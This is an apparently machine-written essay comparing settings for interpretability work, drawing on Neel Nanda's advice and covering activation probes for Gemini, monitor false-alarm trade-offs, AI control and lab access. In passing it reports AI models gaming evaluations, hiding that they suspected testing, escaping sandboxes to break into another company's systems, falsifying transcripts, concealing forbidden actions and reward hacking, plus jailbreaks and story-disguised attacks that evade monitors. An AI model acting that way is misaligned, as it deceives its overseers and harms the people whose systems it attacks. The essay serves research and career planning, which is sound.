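# Interpretability research at a frontier AI lab, in academia or independently: Neel Nanda's advice

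## Neel Nanda, his field and the places to work

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that studies a trained model's internals, as well as its inputs and outputs, to explain what the model does. Researchers work at the companies that build the most capable models, in university groups, or independently on a grant or savings. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has worked in all three settings, though at a university only as an intern. He gives newcomers a lot of advice on entering the field, and much of it is relevant to choosing between these settings.

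### What the research involves

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini, consists of billions of numbers. Simple arithmetic combines them with a user's prompt to produce an answer. Training sets these numbers automatically. It runs the model on a piece of data, adjusts the numbers to improve the output slightly, and repeats this trillions of times. The finished model may write good code, but nobody designed how it does so. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, Nanda compared training to evolution, which also produces intricate structure with no incentive to make it understandable. By that comparison, mechanistic interpretability would be something like the biology of these systems.

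Interpretability researchers can read every number in the model they study, an advantage biologists lack, but they don't know what the numbers mean. These numbers are the parameters, which training has fixed, and the activations, which are the intermediate results the model computes at each layer for a particular prompt.

A probe shows how they can find out a little of it. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations to detect one thing, for instance whether a user is asking for help with a cybercrime. To build one, a researcher collects harmful and harmless prompts and labels them. She runs each prompt through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer as a vector **h**, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Standard statistical methods then find a vector of weights **w** and a constant *b* such that the score

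**w** · **h** + *b*

comes out high for the harmful prompts and low for the harmless ones. From then on **w** and *b* stay fixed. When a new prompt arrives, a monitor computes the score and raises an alarm if it passes a threshold. The calculation costs almost nothing, since the model produces the activations anyway, and cost matters a great deal for a check that a company would run on every prompt. The method depends on a regularity that researchers have found many times over: a concept often corresponds to a single direction in the space of activations, and **w** is an estimate of that direction.

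Nanda and his colleagues tried such probes on requests for things like hate speech, each combined with a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse. They tested on jailbreaks that were not in the probe's training data, because a probe that catches only familiar ones is close to useless. The models often gave the harmful answer, but the probes still flagged the prompts. Nanda's explanation is that the earlier layers still carried the information that the request was harmful, and the jailbreak only stopped that information from leading to a refusal.

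The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the detection rate at 99.9%. Nanda accepted the figure as technically true but played it down. It concerns harmful requests by users, so it is not evidence that a probe would catch a model with harmful aims of its own. Nobody in the test was trying to fool the probe, either. As of mid-2025, people had spent years attacking models' refusals but had had little opportunity to attack probes.

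Whether a probe counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on how strictly one defines the field, and Nanda's own definition has loosened. In early 2023, on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program to recover its source code. The goal was to find the algorithm a network uses. He had done this with a small network that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2). By studying its parameters, he found that it did the sums with Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities. By 2025 he was defining the field as using a model's internals to understand it. A probe meets this definition, though it doesn't reveal the algorithm. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he wrote with Lewis Smith and six other colleagues, explains that his team has changed its work to match. Anthropic's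 team has since moved in the same direction, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

The looser definition changes what a researcher needs from a workplace. Anyone with patience and a rented GPU can reverse-engineer a network that does modular arithmetic, but putting a monitor on Gemini requires access to the model.

### Nanda's route through the field

Nanda has no PhD. He finished an undergraduate degree in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 2020 and did quantitative finance internships at Jane Street and Jump Trading, according to *About Me*, the biography on his website. He had planned to stay on for a master's, but the pandemic made that less attractive, and he had a job offer from Jane Street. He had accepted the arguments about AI risk since his teens but had not acted on them. A careers call with 80,000 Hours put him in touch with AI safety researchers,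 and he decided to spend a year finding out whether he could do their work.

He spent it on three internships, at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, DeepMind, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He told 80,000 Hours that he did not much enjoy any of them, but they convinced him that the problem was real and that he could do useful work on it. Then Chris Olah, whose studies of image models had helped to start the field, offered him a job at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nanda was roughly the fourth person on its interpretability team, and he loved the subject. The team had grown past 25 people by the middle of 2025.

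He left after a few months anyway. According to a profile by 80,000 Hours, he now considers joining Anthropic a great decision that he made for the wrong reasons. He gave too little weight to having Olah as a mentor and to finding this subject more exciting than other kinds of machine learning. He worried too much about whether he wanted to do it for years, when switching later would have been fairly easy. He gives mentorship more weight in his later advice, where he tells people to look first at who would be supervising them.

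He then did independent research. He published a paper that ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, selected as a spotlight, and he produced teaching materials for people new to the field. The period was a success, but according to the same profile, he thinks he got lucky and does not recommend independent work to everyone.

Early 2023 is a better date for Nanda's move to DeepMind than 2022, the year given in the profile. On the AXRP episode released on 4 February 2023, the host, Daniel Filan, introduces him as an independent researcher who will be joining DeepMind at around the time of release. Filan was speaking at the time, while the profile was written later and may give the year Nanda accepted the offer. Wiblin's summary of the July 2025 interview mentions four years at Google DeepMind, which fits neither date and is probably his total time in the field.

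He joined the team expecting to be an ordinary researcher, but its lead stepped down a few months later and Nanda took over with no management experience. In mid-2025 the team had about eight members. He has also mentored about fifty junior researchers, mostly through MATS, a programme in which newcomers spend several months doing safety research under an experienced researcher.

### The places to work

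Nanda also points people towards a fourth group of employers, outside the three familiar settings. He gave the examples below in September 2025.

| Setting | What it is | Places Nanda names |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | A company that trains the most capable AI models; researchers are employees and report to a manager | Anthropic, OpenAI, his own team at Google DeepMind |
| University group | A professor's research group, in which PhD students typically spend four to six years | David Bau's group at Northeastern; Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas's at Harvard |
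| Independent work | Research outside any company or university, on savings or a grant | Open Philanthropy's early-career funding, as a source of grants |
| Organisations in between | Employers that study AI models without being a frontier lab or a university | Transluce, Goodfire, the UK AI Security Institute |

The organisations in the last row are of different kinds. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab. Goodfire is a start-up that sells interpretability; it had recently raised $50 million and was hiring for products and more basic research. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and has its own interpretability team, which was not recruiting when Nanda listed it.

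In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda says that a PhD student usually has a lot of autonomy and little support, which makes some people thrive and others miserable. He says a company offers larger projects, more resources and better engineering training, but usually less say over what to work on. This varies, he adds, because some industry teams give their members real freedom and others want an engineer to carry out a fixed plan. Independent researchers have no manager to overrule them, but they also have no colleagues nearby and no supervisor unless they find one. MATS exists to fill that gap.

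People move between these settings more easily than the table suggests. A PhD student can take a year's leave to try a job. A MATS participant may come from a degree course or an unrelated career and join a lab a few months later. Most newcomers are deciding where to spend the next year or two, and Nanda's advice makes more sense for that decision than for planning a whole career.

### Where his advice comes from

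Most of Nanda's advice here comes from two sources. The first is his long written guide to becoming a mechanistic interpretability researcher, which covers what to learn, how to find a mentor, where to apply and whether to do a PhD. He last revised it on 2 September 2025, apart from adding some pointers to newer work in December. The second is the 80,000 Hours interview, which Wiblin recorded on 17 and 21 July 2025. The first part is mainly about the science. The second part, recorded on 21 July, contains the career advice and compares working inside and outside a company. 80,000 Hours published the second part on 15 September 2025 as *Neel Nanda on leading a Google DeepMind team at 26* (2025).

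*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, and a talk from the same days, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), explain which problems Nanda's team now thinks are worth working on. They affect the choice of workplace only indirectly, by changing which research seems valuable. The following sections therefore compare settings using remarks he made for several purposes, most of them in the summer of 2025. Where he spoke about only one setting, this should not be read as a judgment on the others.

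Taken together, Nanda's remarks suggest that the particular supervisor and team matter more than whether the employer is a company or a university. For someone who wants to get a safety technique into a company's deployed models, the best place to be is that company's own safety team. Independent work can build the public record that gets a person hired, though Nanda does not present his own period of independent work as an example to follow.

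### The biases he admits

Nanda is open about how his position might bias his advice. He has no PhD and believes his career would have gone much worse if he had tried to get one. He also hires for a lab. He persuaded Josh Engels, a PhD student in interpretability whose work he admired, to drop out a few years early and join his team. He told 80,000 Hours that this was the right call, but admitted, "I know I'm very biased". He says he tells candidates when he is unsure whether his team is their best option. Even so, a person deciding between a doctorate and a job at Google DeepMind should get a second opinion from someone who isn't recruiting.

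Perhaps more importantly, Nanda admits elsewhere in the interview that he finds it somewhat hard to maintain a view that differs sharply from those of the people around him. He gives this as a reason for people like him to avoid companies with a weak safety culture, but it applies equally to his own opinion of frontier labs, which he has formed largely from inside two of them.

Asked how he had done so much by the age of 26, Nanda answered that it was "mostly luck". He explained that he had entered a tiny field just before it took off, and that in a field growing that fast, people can quickly become among the most experienced for reasons only loosely related to ability. Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. A newcomer in late 2026 cannot repeat that timing. A few months at Anthropic and a stretch of independent work led to a job at DeepMind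 when hardly anyone had comparable experience, so Nanda's path is weak evidence about what the same steps would lead to now.

Nanda's advice on how to do research and what a good supervisor provides draws on broader experience, since he has watched about fifty people learn. He still warns that he selects a certain kind of person, that interpretability is an unusual field, and that he easily slips into assuming other people think as he does.

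## Getting research used in deployed models, from inside and outside a lab

Nanda argues for working at a frontier lab mostly because it helps get research adopted. A safety technique will be used in a company's deployed models only if someone persuades the company to use it. He thinks the company's own safety team is much better placed to do this than anyone outside.

### Why useful safety work goes undone

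Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he used to doubt whether a safety team could change much. He reasoned like an investor who doesn't try to beat the stock market. He thought somebody was probably already doing any safety work that would make the company money, and that nobody would allow the rest.

He now thinks this was badly wrong, because companies are "not efficient markets internally". Financial markets are full of people whose job is to spot mispriced assets, but companies generally have nobody whose job is to look across the whole organisation for things it should be doing and isn't. People are busy, and many machine learning engineers prefer to fix the problems they can see today because future ones are so hard to predict. Nanda finds that reasonable in many contexts, but some safety problems take so long to fix that someone has to start early. As a result, plenty of projects that nobody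 opposes don't happen unless a safety team does them.

Researchers inside a lab are more likely to see a technique used, because useful work remains undone and they have the knowledge and access to do it. Nanda's team knows which evaluations the decision makers care about, including some that aren't public. It can also work directly on Gemini and write the code itself.

This is a good argument for a fairly narrow conclusion. It doesn't show that any particular new hire will find one of these neglected projects. It also covers adoption by only one company, while several might adopt a technique that an outsider publishes.

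Wiblin raised a different problem, that if safety work makes the product better, the company should fund it whether or not a safety-minded researcher is there. Nanda replied that companies do fix problems once they become pressing, but they do so in a hurry and use the standard remedy, which is to add training data that corrects the behaviour. That often works, but he doesn't expect it to work for deception, and he wants other tools ready by the time anyone needs them.

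Nanda likes the labs' published risk frameworks for the same reason. In them, a company says in advance what safeguards it will have when a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. He calls the effect "managed crises". For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for its ability to help with cyberattacks, which created a lot of interest in building safeguards before a model crossed the danger threshold.

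### Four tests for adoption

According to Nanda, the people who decide what goes into a frontier model care about effectiveness, side effects, running cost and implementation cost.

A technique is effective if it solves the problem and decision makers agree that it is a problem. Side effects are the technique's effects on ordinary use. Nanda says academics often overlook them, and that papers on monitors often don't check how frequently the monitor goes off on normal traffic.

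A made-up example shows why that matters so much. Suppose users send 1,000,000 prompts, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and misfires on 1% of the rest. It catches 9 harmful prompts and raises about 10,000 false alarms. In general, if a share *p* of prompts is harmful, the monitor detects a share *d* of those, and it misfires on a share *f* of the others, then the share of alarms that are real is

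*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

which here comes to about 0.09%, or fewer than one alarm in a thousand. Perfect detection would add a single hit. Halving the misfire rate would remove 5,000 false alarms. For even half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could misfire on only about nine harmless prompts in a million. If an alarm blocks the answer, a monitor that looks excellent in a paper would annoy thousands of customers for every handful of attackers it stopped. A company can instead use the alarm to trigger a second, more careful check, which then has to cover about 1% of the traffic.

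Fine-tuning a model on some extra data adds almost nothing to its running cost, while having a second large language model read every prompt is very expensive.

Nanda thinks people tend to forget how much work it takes to implement a technique in a deployed model. His example is an imaginary product called "Golden Rule Gemini", named after Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had turned up that concept in its activations. Suppose someone wanted to do the same with the concept "be ethical" in Gemini. The extra arithmetic would be minuscule, but someone would have to insert it into a complex stack of matrix multiplications that engineers have optimised for doing something else. Other teams that use the same code to serve their own models would have to work out whether the change affects them, and some would resist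 it just because it might. Changing the model's architecture would be harder still, since it would also involve the people who train the model. A classifier that only reads the model's text output meets much less resistance.

Nanda advises looking for common ground with people who have more immediate concerns. If another team wants a technique for its own reasons, it will help get it adopted. A later variant that matters more for safety is then a small addition to infrastructure that is already running. It also helps to bring finished code, because busy engineers would much rather approve a change than write one.

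### The Gemini probes

The best-documented example from Nanda's team is a set of probes for detecting cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built them. Nanda, one of the seven authors, had an advisory role. Josh Engels, the PhD student he had persuaded to drop out, wrote the first draft.

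The main difficulty was long prompts. A simple linear probe scores each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the scores over the whole prompt. If 100 harmful tokens score +5 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. When the team hid attack requests in very long stretches of ordinary code, the linear probe missed 99% of them. The team selected a design that missed only 3%. It takes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere cannot lower the score of a short request. Training an existing type of probe on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

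The team compared the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they prompted to do the same classification.

| Test prompts | Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short cybersecurity questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
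| Attacks that build up over a conversation | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests with known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attack requests that an AI rewrote as stories | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted total | Both | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The probe performs almost as well as the language model overall and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The two can also be combined, with the probe classifying the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination sent fewer than one prompt in ten to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, although the error bars overlap.

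Kramár and colleagues chose the alarm threshold mainly to limit false alarms. Their weighted total counts the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. With an earlier weighting of fifty times, the same probe design misfired on only 0.21% of ordinary short prompts but missed 16.7% of short attacks. The team changed that weighting because it missed too many attacks. Applied to the made-up million prompts above, the final setting would give about 9 hits and 7,000 false alarms, and the earlier one about 8 hits and 2,100 false alarms. The choice between them depends on how much a company minds refusing an innocent customer, which statistical theory can't settle.

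The results informed a deployment of probes in the public versions of Gemini, so at least one interpretability technique has passed all four tests at a frontier lab. But probes don't solve misuse. The 42.5% in the table comes from attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as stories, and the paper reports that its methods do little against attackers who adapt. These results are much weaker than the 99.9% detection rate that Wiblin quoted for the team's earlier experiments.

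The project also supports much of what Nanda says about insiders. The team tested for false alarms on real traffic from Google products, with personal details removed. To judge whether a disguised attack had worked, they compared Gemini's answer with that of an unreleased version without safety training. An outsider could not have added probes to the production system, and the team thanks fifteen people, about twice the number of authors, from a separate Google group for their work on that.

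Outsiders supplied some of the ideas. Linear probes go back to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, and Kramár and colleagues took the sliding windows from another group's recent work. Kramár's team also tried their designs on a small open-weight model with public datasets, so anyone could continue that part of the work.

### What companies adopt

Rohin Shah, who heads the safety and alignment team for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Google DeepMind, gave Wiblin a similar account in December 2025. Shah is Nanda's manager, so his account adds detail from the same lab but isn't an independent check.

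A company building a model like Gemini has to produce a single set of parameters that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, speaking many languages, running fast and being safe. A change that improves one of these can unexpectedly damage others. Shah says the company could do many things to improve safety, but only a few at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they can't fix everything.

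Shah concludes from this that people who see the labs as opponents would do better to think of a company as "apathetic". He thinks the company does care, but that a proposal has the best chance if it spells out exactly what to do and why none of the other requirements will suffer. He also says his team has plenty of ideas and mostly lacks people to implement them, so it now leans more towards hiring software engineers who are happy to do the obvious thing and get it into the product.

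If implementation is the bottleneck, Nanda's case for insiders is stronger, because an extra person inside the lab is worth more than an extra idea from outside. But his case is weaker if the lab can make only a few safety changes at a time, because some of the neglected work he describes will stay undone no matter how many researchers it hires.

### Influence from outside

Nanda advises outsiders who want their research used in deployed models to convince a lab's safety team, rather than the whole company, that the idea deserves some of the team's time. The safety team can then gather the rest of the evidence and argue for the idea internally.

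His four tests still apply to outside researchers, who save the safety team a lot of work if they report how often a monitor misfires on harmless prompts, what it costs and how many teams would have to change their code. Nanda also advises against writing to the most senior person. Shah, for example, is too busy to help much. Someone who joined the team in the past year may have time for a conversation, will know enough to be useful, and can pass a promising idea on to senior colleagues.

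Nanda praises two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, for talking to people at the labs throughout a project. Redwood works on AI control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to, and METR measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. He thinks talking to labs during the research works much better than trying to get attention for it afterwards, though he admits this is "easier said than done".

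When Wiblin asked which outside research had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah named Redwood's work on control. The company had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood added a way to evaluate that monitoring, and in particular a distinction between models that a developer can trust and models it can't. Shah expects that, in the medium term, the company will probably rely on arguments of this kind to make the case that Gemini is safe from misalignment, at least when its own staff use it. Redwood's framework may have spread so well because it is conceptual and doesn't require access to anyone's serving code.

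### Can a researcher steer a company?

Beth Barnes, who runs METR, is more sceptical about joining a lab. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in early 2025, she said that people who join labs hoping to shift their colleagues' views have a pretty bad track record, and that many have given up and left. She finds the plan especially odd for introverted technical people who in practice spend eight hours a day coding.

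She accepts three reasons for joining a lab. One is a real talent for institutional politics and the intention to make it most of the job. Another is to put safety measures into the production system, or at least be close enough to run the basic tests. The third is being someone who would blow the whistle on serious misconduct, which takes more courage than most people have. For general research, including most interpretability work, she prefers being outside a lab, because outsiders can share results and collaborate more easily, and a lab will more readily adopt a method that didn't come from a competitor.

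When Wiblin raised doubts about steering, Nanda said there was "definitely some truth" in them. He thinks that joining a lab out of concern for safety is probably better than nothing, but that people do much better with a plan. One plan is to become a technical adviser whom decision makers trust. That takes a lot of time away from research, and it requires saying so when a claim is scaremongering, because otherwise nobody will listen when something is actually worrying.

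Nanda says most people who improve safety at Google DeepMind don't do office politics. A few senior people, such as Shah and Anca Dragan, deal with the rest of the organisation. The others support them by showing that a technique works, making it cheaper or writing the code.

Barnes and Nanda hardly disagree about deployment, because someone who wants to put a probe into Gemini has one of Barnes's three good reasons for joining a lab. They disagree about researchers whose results would be useful to everyone. Barnes has the better argument there, since Nanda's points about code and internal evaluations matter much less for such work. Neither offers systematic evidence about influence. Barnes relies on the people she has seen leave, and Nanda mainly on his own team. By his account, the whole team's influence also depends on a few senior people, so it would help a candidate to find out who they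 are at a given lab and whether they are likely to stay.

That question is harder at a lab with less interest in safety. Nanda wants every frontier lab to have an excellent safety team, but he thinks many people would achieve little at a lab like this. Such a job suits someone who has experience of getting things done in organisations, makes their own opportunities, and can work with people they disagree with on important matters without finding it a daily strain. They also need to think independently, which Nanda finds somewhat hard himself. A good project there would be one the company wants anyway. His example is monitoring a model's written reasoning to catch it cheating on its tasks, which improves the product now and could later support stricter controls.

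### Whether a lab's safety work does good

All of this assumes that it is good for a lab to have more safety techniques, an assumption some critics reject. They point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was both an alignment method and a breakthrough in making chatbots marketable. Developers can use tests for dangerous abilities as targets for improvement, and a deep understanding of how networks work could help engineers build more efficient ones. On this view, most safety work at labs either helps them build stronger models or gives them an excuse to, while the hard problems of alignment remain unsolved.

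Nanda thinks that "isn't this capabilities work?" is a poor objection to safety research. Such research aims to make models do what people want, which also makes them more useful, so he would sooner criticise safety work that has no route to being useful. He makes an exception for work such as evaluations, which helps in a different way. For safety research in general, he would ask whether it "differentially" advances safety, meaning that it does more for safety than general progress in AI would. Work that greatly advanced both safety and capabilities might be excellent.

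This is a sensible way to choose between projects, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The Gemini probes pass Nanda's test, since a monitor for cyberattacks doesn't make Gemini more capable. But under a framework that requires safeguards at a certain level of capability, a working monitor also allows the company to release a more dangerous model. If the company would otherwise have held the model back, the monitor speeds up its release. Nanda's remarks about rushed fixes suggest he expects something like the opposite case, where the company would have released the model anyway with a worse safeguard and the monitor reduces the risk.

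The argument grew sharper in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that earlier resignations had come with similar warnings, but that this time key people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Evidently, people can accept that view and continue to work there.

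On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who co-wrote the 2016 paper on probes, asked them not to. In his open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he concedes that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public. But he argues that the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio also writes that LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, needs people like his readers. He is recruiting too, so his offer deserves the same caution as Nanda's.

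Bengio's claim is about the race as a whole, so a successful probe does little to refute it. A safety team can get every technique it proposes into production while the company still moves too fast. Nanda gives researchers good advice on making a given model safer. But better monitors won't change the companies' incentives, and someone who thinks the pace is the main danger needs a way to do that.

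Joe Benton reached this conclusion as a member of Anthropic's safety team. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he says that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that the public can't restrain conduct it can't see. He left for METR, hoping to shift those incentives by showing that independent checks are possible. METR is one of the two outside organisations that Nanda singles out for talking to the labs while research is still under way.

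## Access to models, choice of research question and freedom to publish

Independent checks depend on access, and METR's access at OpenAI was limited. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their sealed-off environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own writing. METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It could not question the main model involved or read its activations.

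OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't query the model either, so an employee might have had no better access. A job at a lab therefore doesn't guarantee access to the model a researcher most wants to study, and candidates should ask which models' internals the interpretability team can examine, and at what stage.

### What open-weight models can answer

A lot of interpretability research doesn't need a lab's models. Nanda tells newcomers that modest compute is enough. He recommends TransformerLens, a standard software library, for models of up to about 9 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 9-billion-parameter model takes up 18 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one rented graphics card. A model with 35 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes and just fits on an 80-gigabyte data-centre card. The largest Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405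 billion parameters and needs eleven of those cards just to hold it.

Shared facilities help researchers study the largest models. David Bau of Northeastern leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, which keeps large open-weight models running on shared hardware. A researcher uses its library, nnsight, to write a short program specifying which activations to record or change. The remote machines run the model and send back the results. In September 2025, Nanda pointed newcomers to nnsight as a way to work on the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

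Labs can still run bigger experiments. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* (2025), Bilal Chughtai lists compute among the reasons for joining one. He wrote the essay shortly before starting on a lab's safety team, and by the end of that year he was a co-author of Nanda's team's post on pragmatic interpretability. One reader of the essay replied that people overrate lab infrastructure, and that it makes larger experiments possible but doesn't make ordinary ones more efficient.

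In November 2026, the interpretability start-up Goodfire showed how much a well-funded outsider can do with open weights. It studied neurons, the units inside a network that each output a single number. Much of the field had stopped trying to interpret neurons individually, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

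Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, returned to studying single neurons, using an open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe in plain language what each one does. Given only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the other model had to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values back into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

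Cammarata, who co-wrote the study, goes much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He writes that it is now possible to understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. His preliminary estimate for the smaller Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of the cases he counts have one main job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. In 2023, his own project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

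The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) is about this work, which is hard to reconcile with the published view of Nanda's team. Smith, Nanda and their colleagues wrote in December 2025 that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach. Goodfire's results don't settle whether it is, because predicting when a neuron fires falls far short of explaining how millions of neurons produce an answer together. But Tigges and colleagues used a model that anyone can download, so a sceptical PhD student can test their claims without asking a company's permission.

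Open weights are less useful for finding out where a behaviour came from, since many developers release a model without its training data. Ai2, a nonprofit institute, is an exception. In September 2026 it described how Goodfire had used Ai2's fully open training materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and then test fixes. Researchers outside Google and Anthropic can do this for Gemini or Claude only if the company gives them access.

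### What needs a lab's own models

Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good example of research that only insiders could do in time. On the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. In a talk that December, Nanda stressed that this simple method had worked better than more complicated ones. An outsider could have tried the method on Qwen, but only Anthropic could use it to check Sonnet 4.5 before release.

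Labs sometimes publish an interpretability method without releasing the model they used it on. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first turns a list of activations into a description in English. The second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone, and both are rewarded for a close match. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where Claude believed it was under evaluation but didn't say so. The team released its code, along with trained versions for popular open models. Outsiders can therefore check and improve the method, but they can't run it on Claude.

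The J-lens, another Anthropic technique, has already improved in this way. It reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation by averaging many measurements of how small changes in the activations affect what comes later. Some of these measurements are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activations into clusters and largely discards the bad ones. Kola Ayonrinde led the project in the Anthropic Fellows Program and released the code, with a demonstration on an open-weight Qwen model.

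Access is therefore a strong reason to work at a lab for someone who wants to find out what is wrong with a particular model before its public release, but a much weaker one for someone who wants to know how language models work in general.

A few outside organisations now get some access of both kinds. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors that will work inside the company. Depending on the assessment, they can see training data, source code and checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training). Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to monitor and debug training runs by studying the models' internals. Two months earlier, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) described probes that detect when a model is cheating on its task, which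 a company would want to know during training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks Goodfire's part in it looks a lot like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also says the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The Information, in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* (2026), reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which Anthropic backs, and that Goodfire turned it down. A Goodfire researcher may now get to study a frontier model during training without working for a frontier lab, but OpenAI decides how much access she gets.

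### Who chooses the question

Nanda thinks the autonomy of a PhD is good training for setting a research agenda. His own team has a lot of freedom too, but Chughtai warns newcomers not to expect that at a lab. He writes that unless a lab researcher is quite senior or has unusual freedom, most of their impact will come from speeding up an existing agenda. He adds that most promising safety agendas began outside the labs, which adopted them once they had shown promise. His latest example is Redwood's work on AI control.

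Interpretability itself fits this pattern poorly. At OpenAI, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata did much of the early work on circuits, the groups of connected neurons that carry out a step of a computation, and Olah continued it at Anthropic. Nobody has counted the outside agendas that failed, either. Still, Chughtai's point matters to a newcomer with an unusual idea, who may find it easier to spend two years on it in a PhD than to persuade a manager that it deserves two months.

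Joining a lab for its agenda is also risky because the agenda can change. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at once, in the hope that people can understand each feature. The team found designs that reproduced the original activations more accurately, but didn't know how accurate they had to be to be reliable. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that a probe built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

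Smith and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure progress on "proxy tasks", which have a clear result and stand in for the real goal. One such task is getting a model to stop noticing that it is being tested. They say ambitious reverse-engineering shouldn't necessarily stop, and they can't rule out that it would work with more time. But they call on researchers who share their goals, in academia as well as industry, to join them in the pragmatic work.

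Anthropic's team held a similar ambition for longer. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the team has historically focused on a long-term effort to break models into interpretable parts and explain fully how the parts work together. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Reading what models write may therefore catch less. Another reason is that Claude has attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs people who can find out why.

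The team still does basic science, studying how models think and how training generalises. But two of the best-known interpretability teams now spend less time on the field's original goal. Someone who wants to pursue that goal for years will probably have more freedom to do so at a university or a company like Goodfire. Someone who wants to investigate a closed model's recent behaviour should try to work with the lab that built it, as an employee or an assessor.

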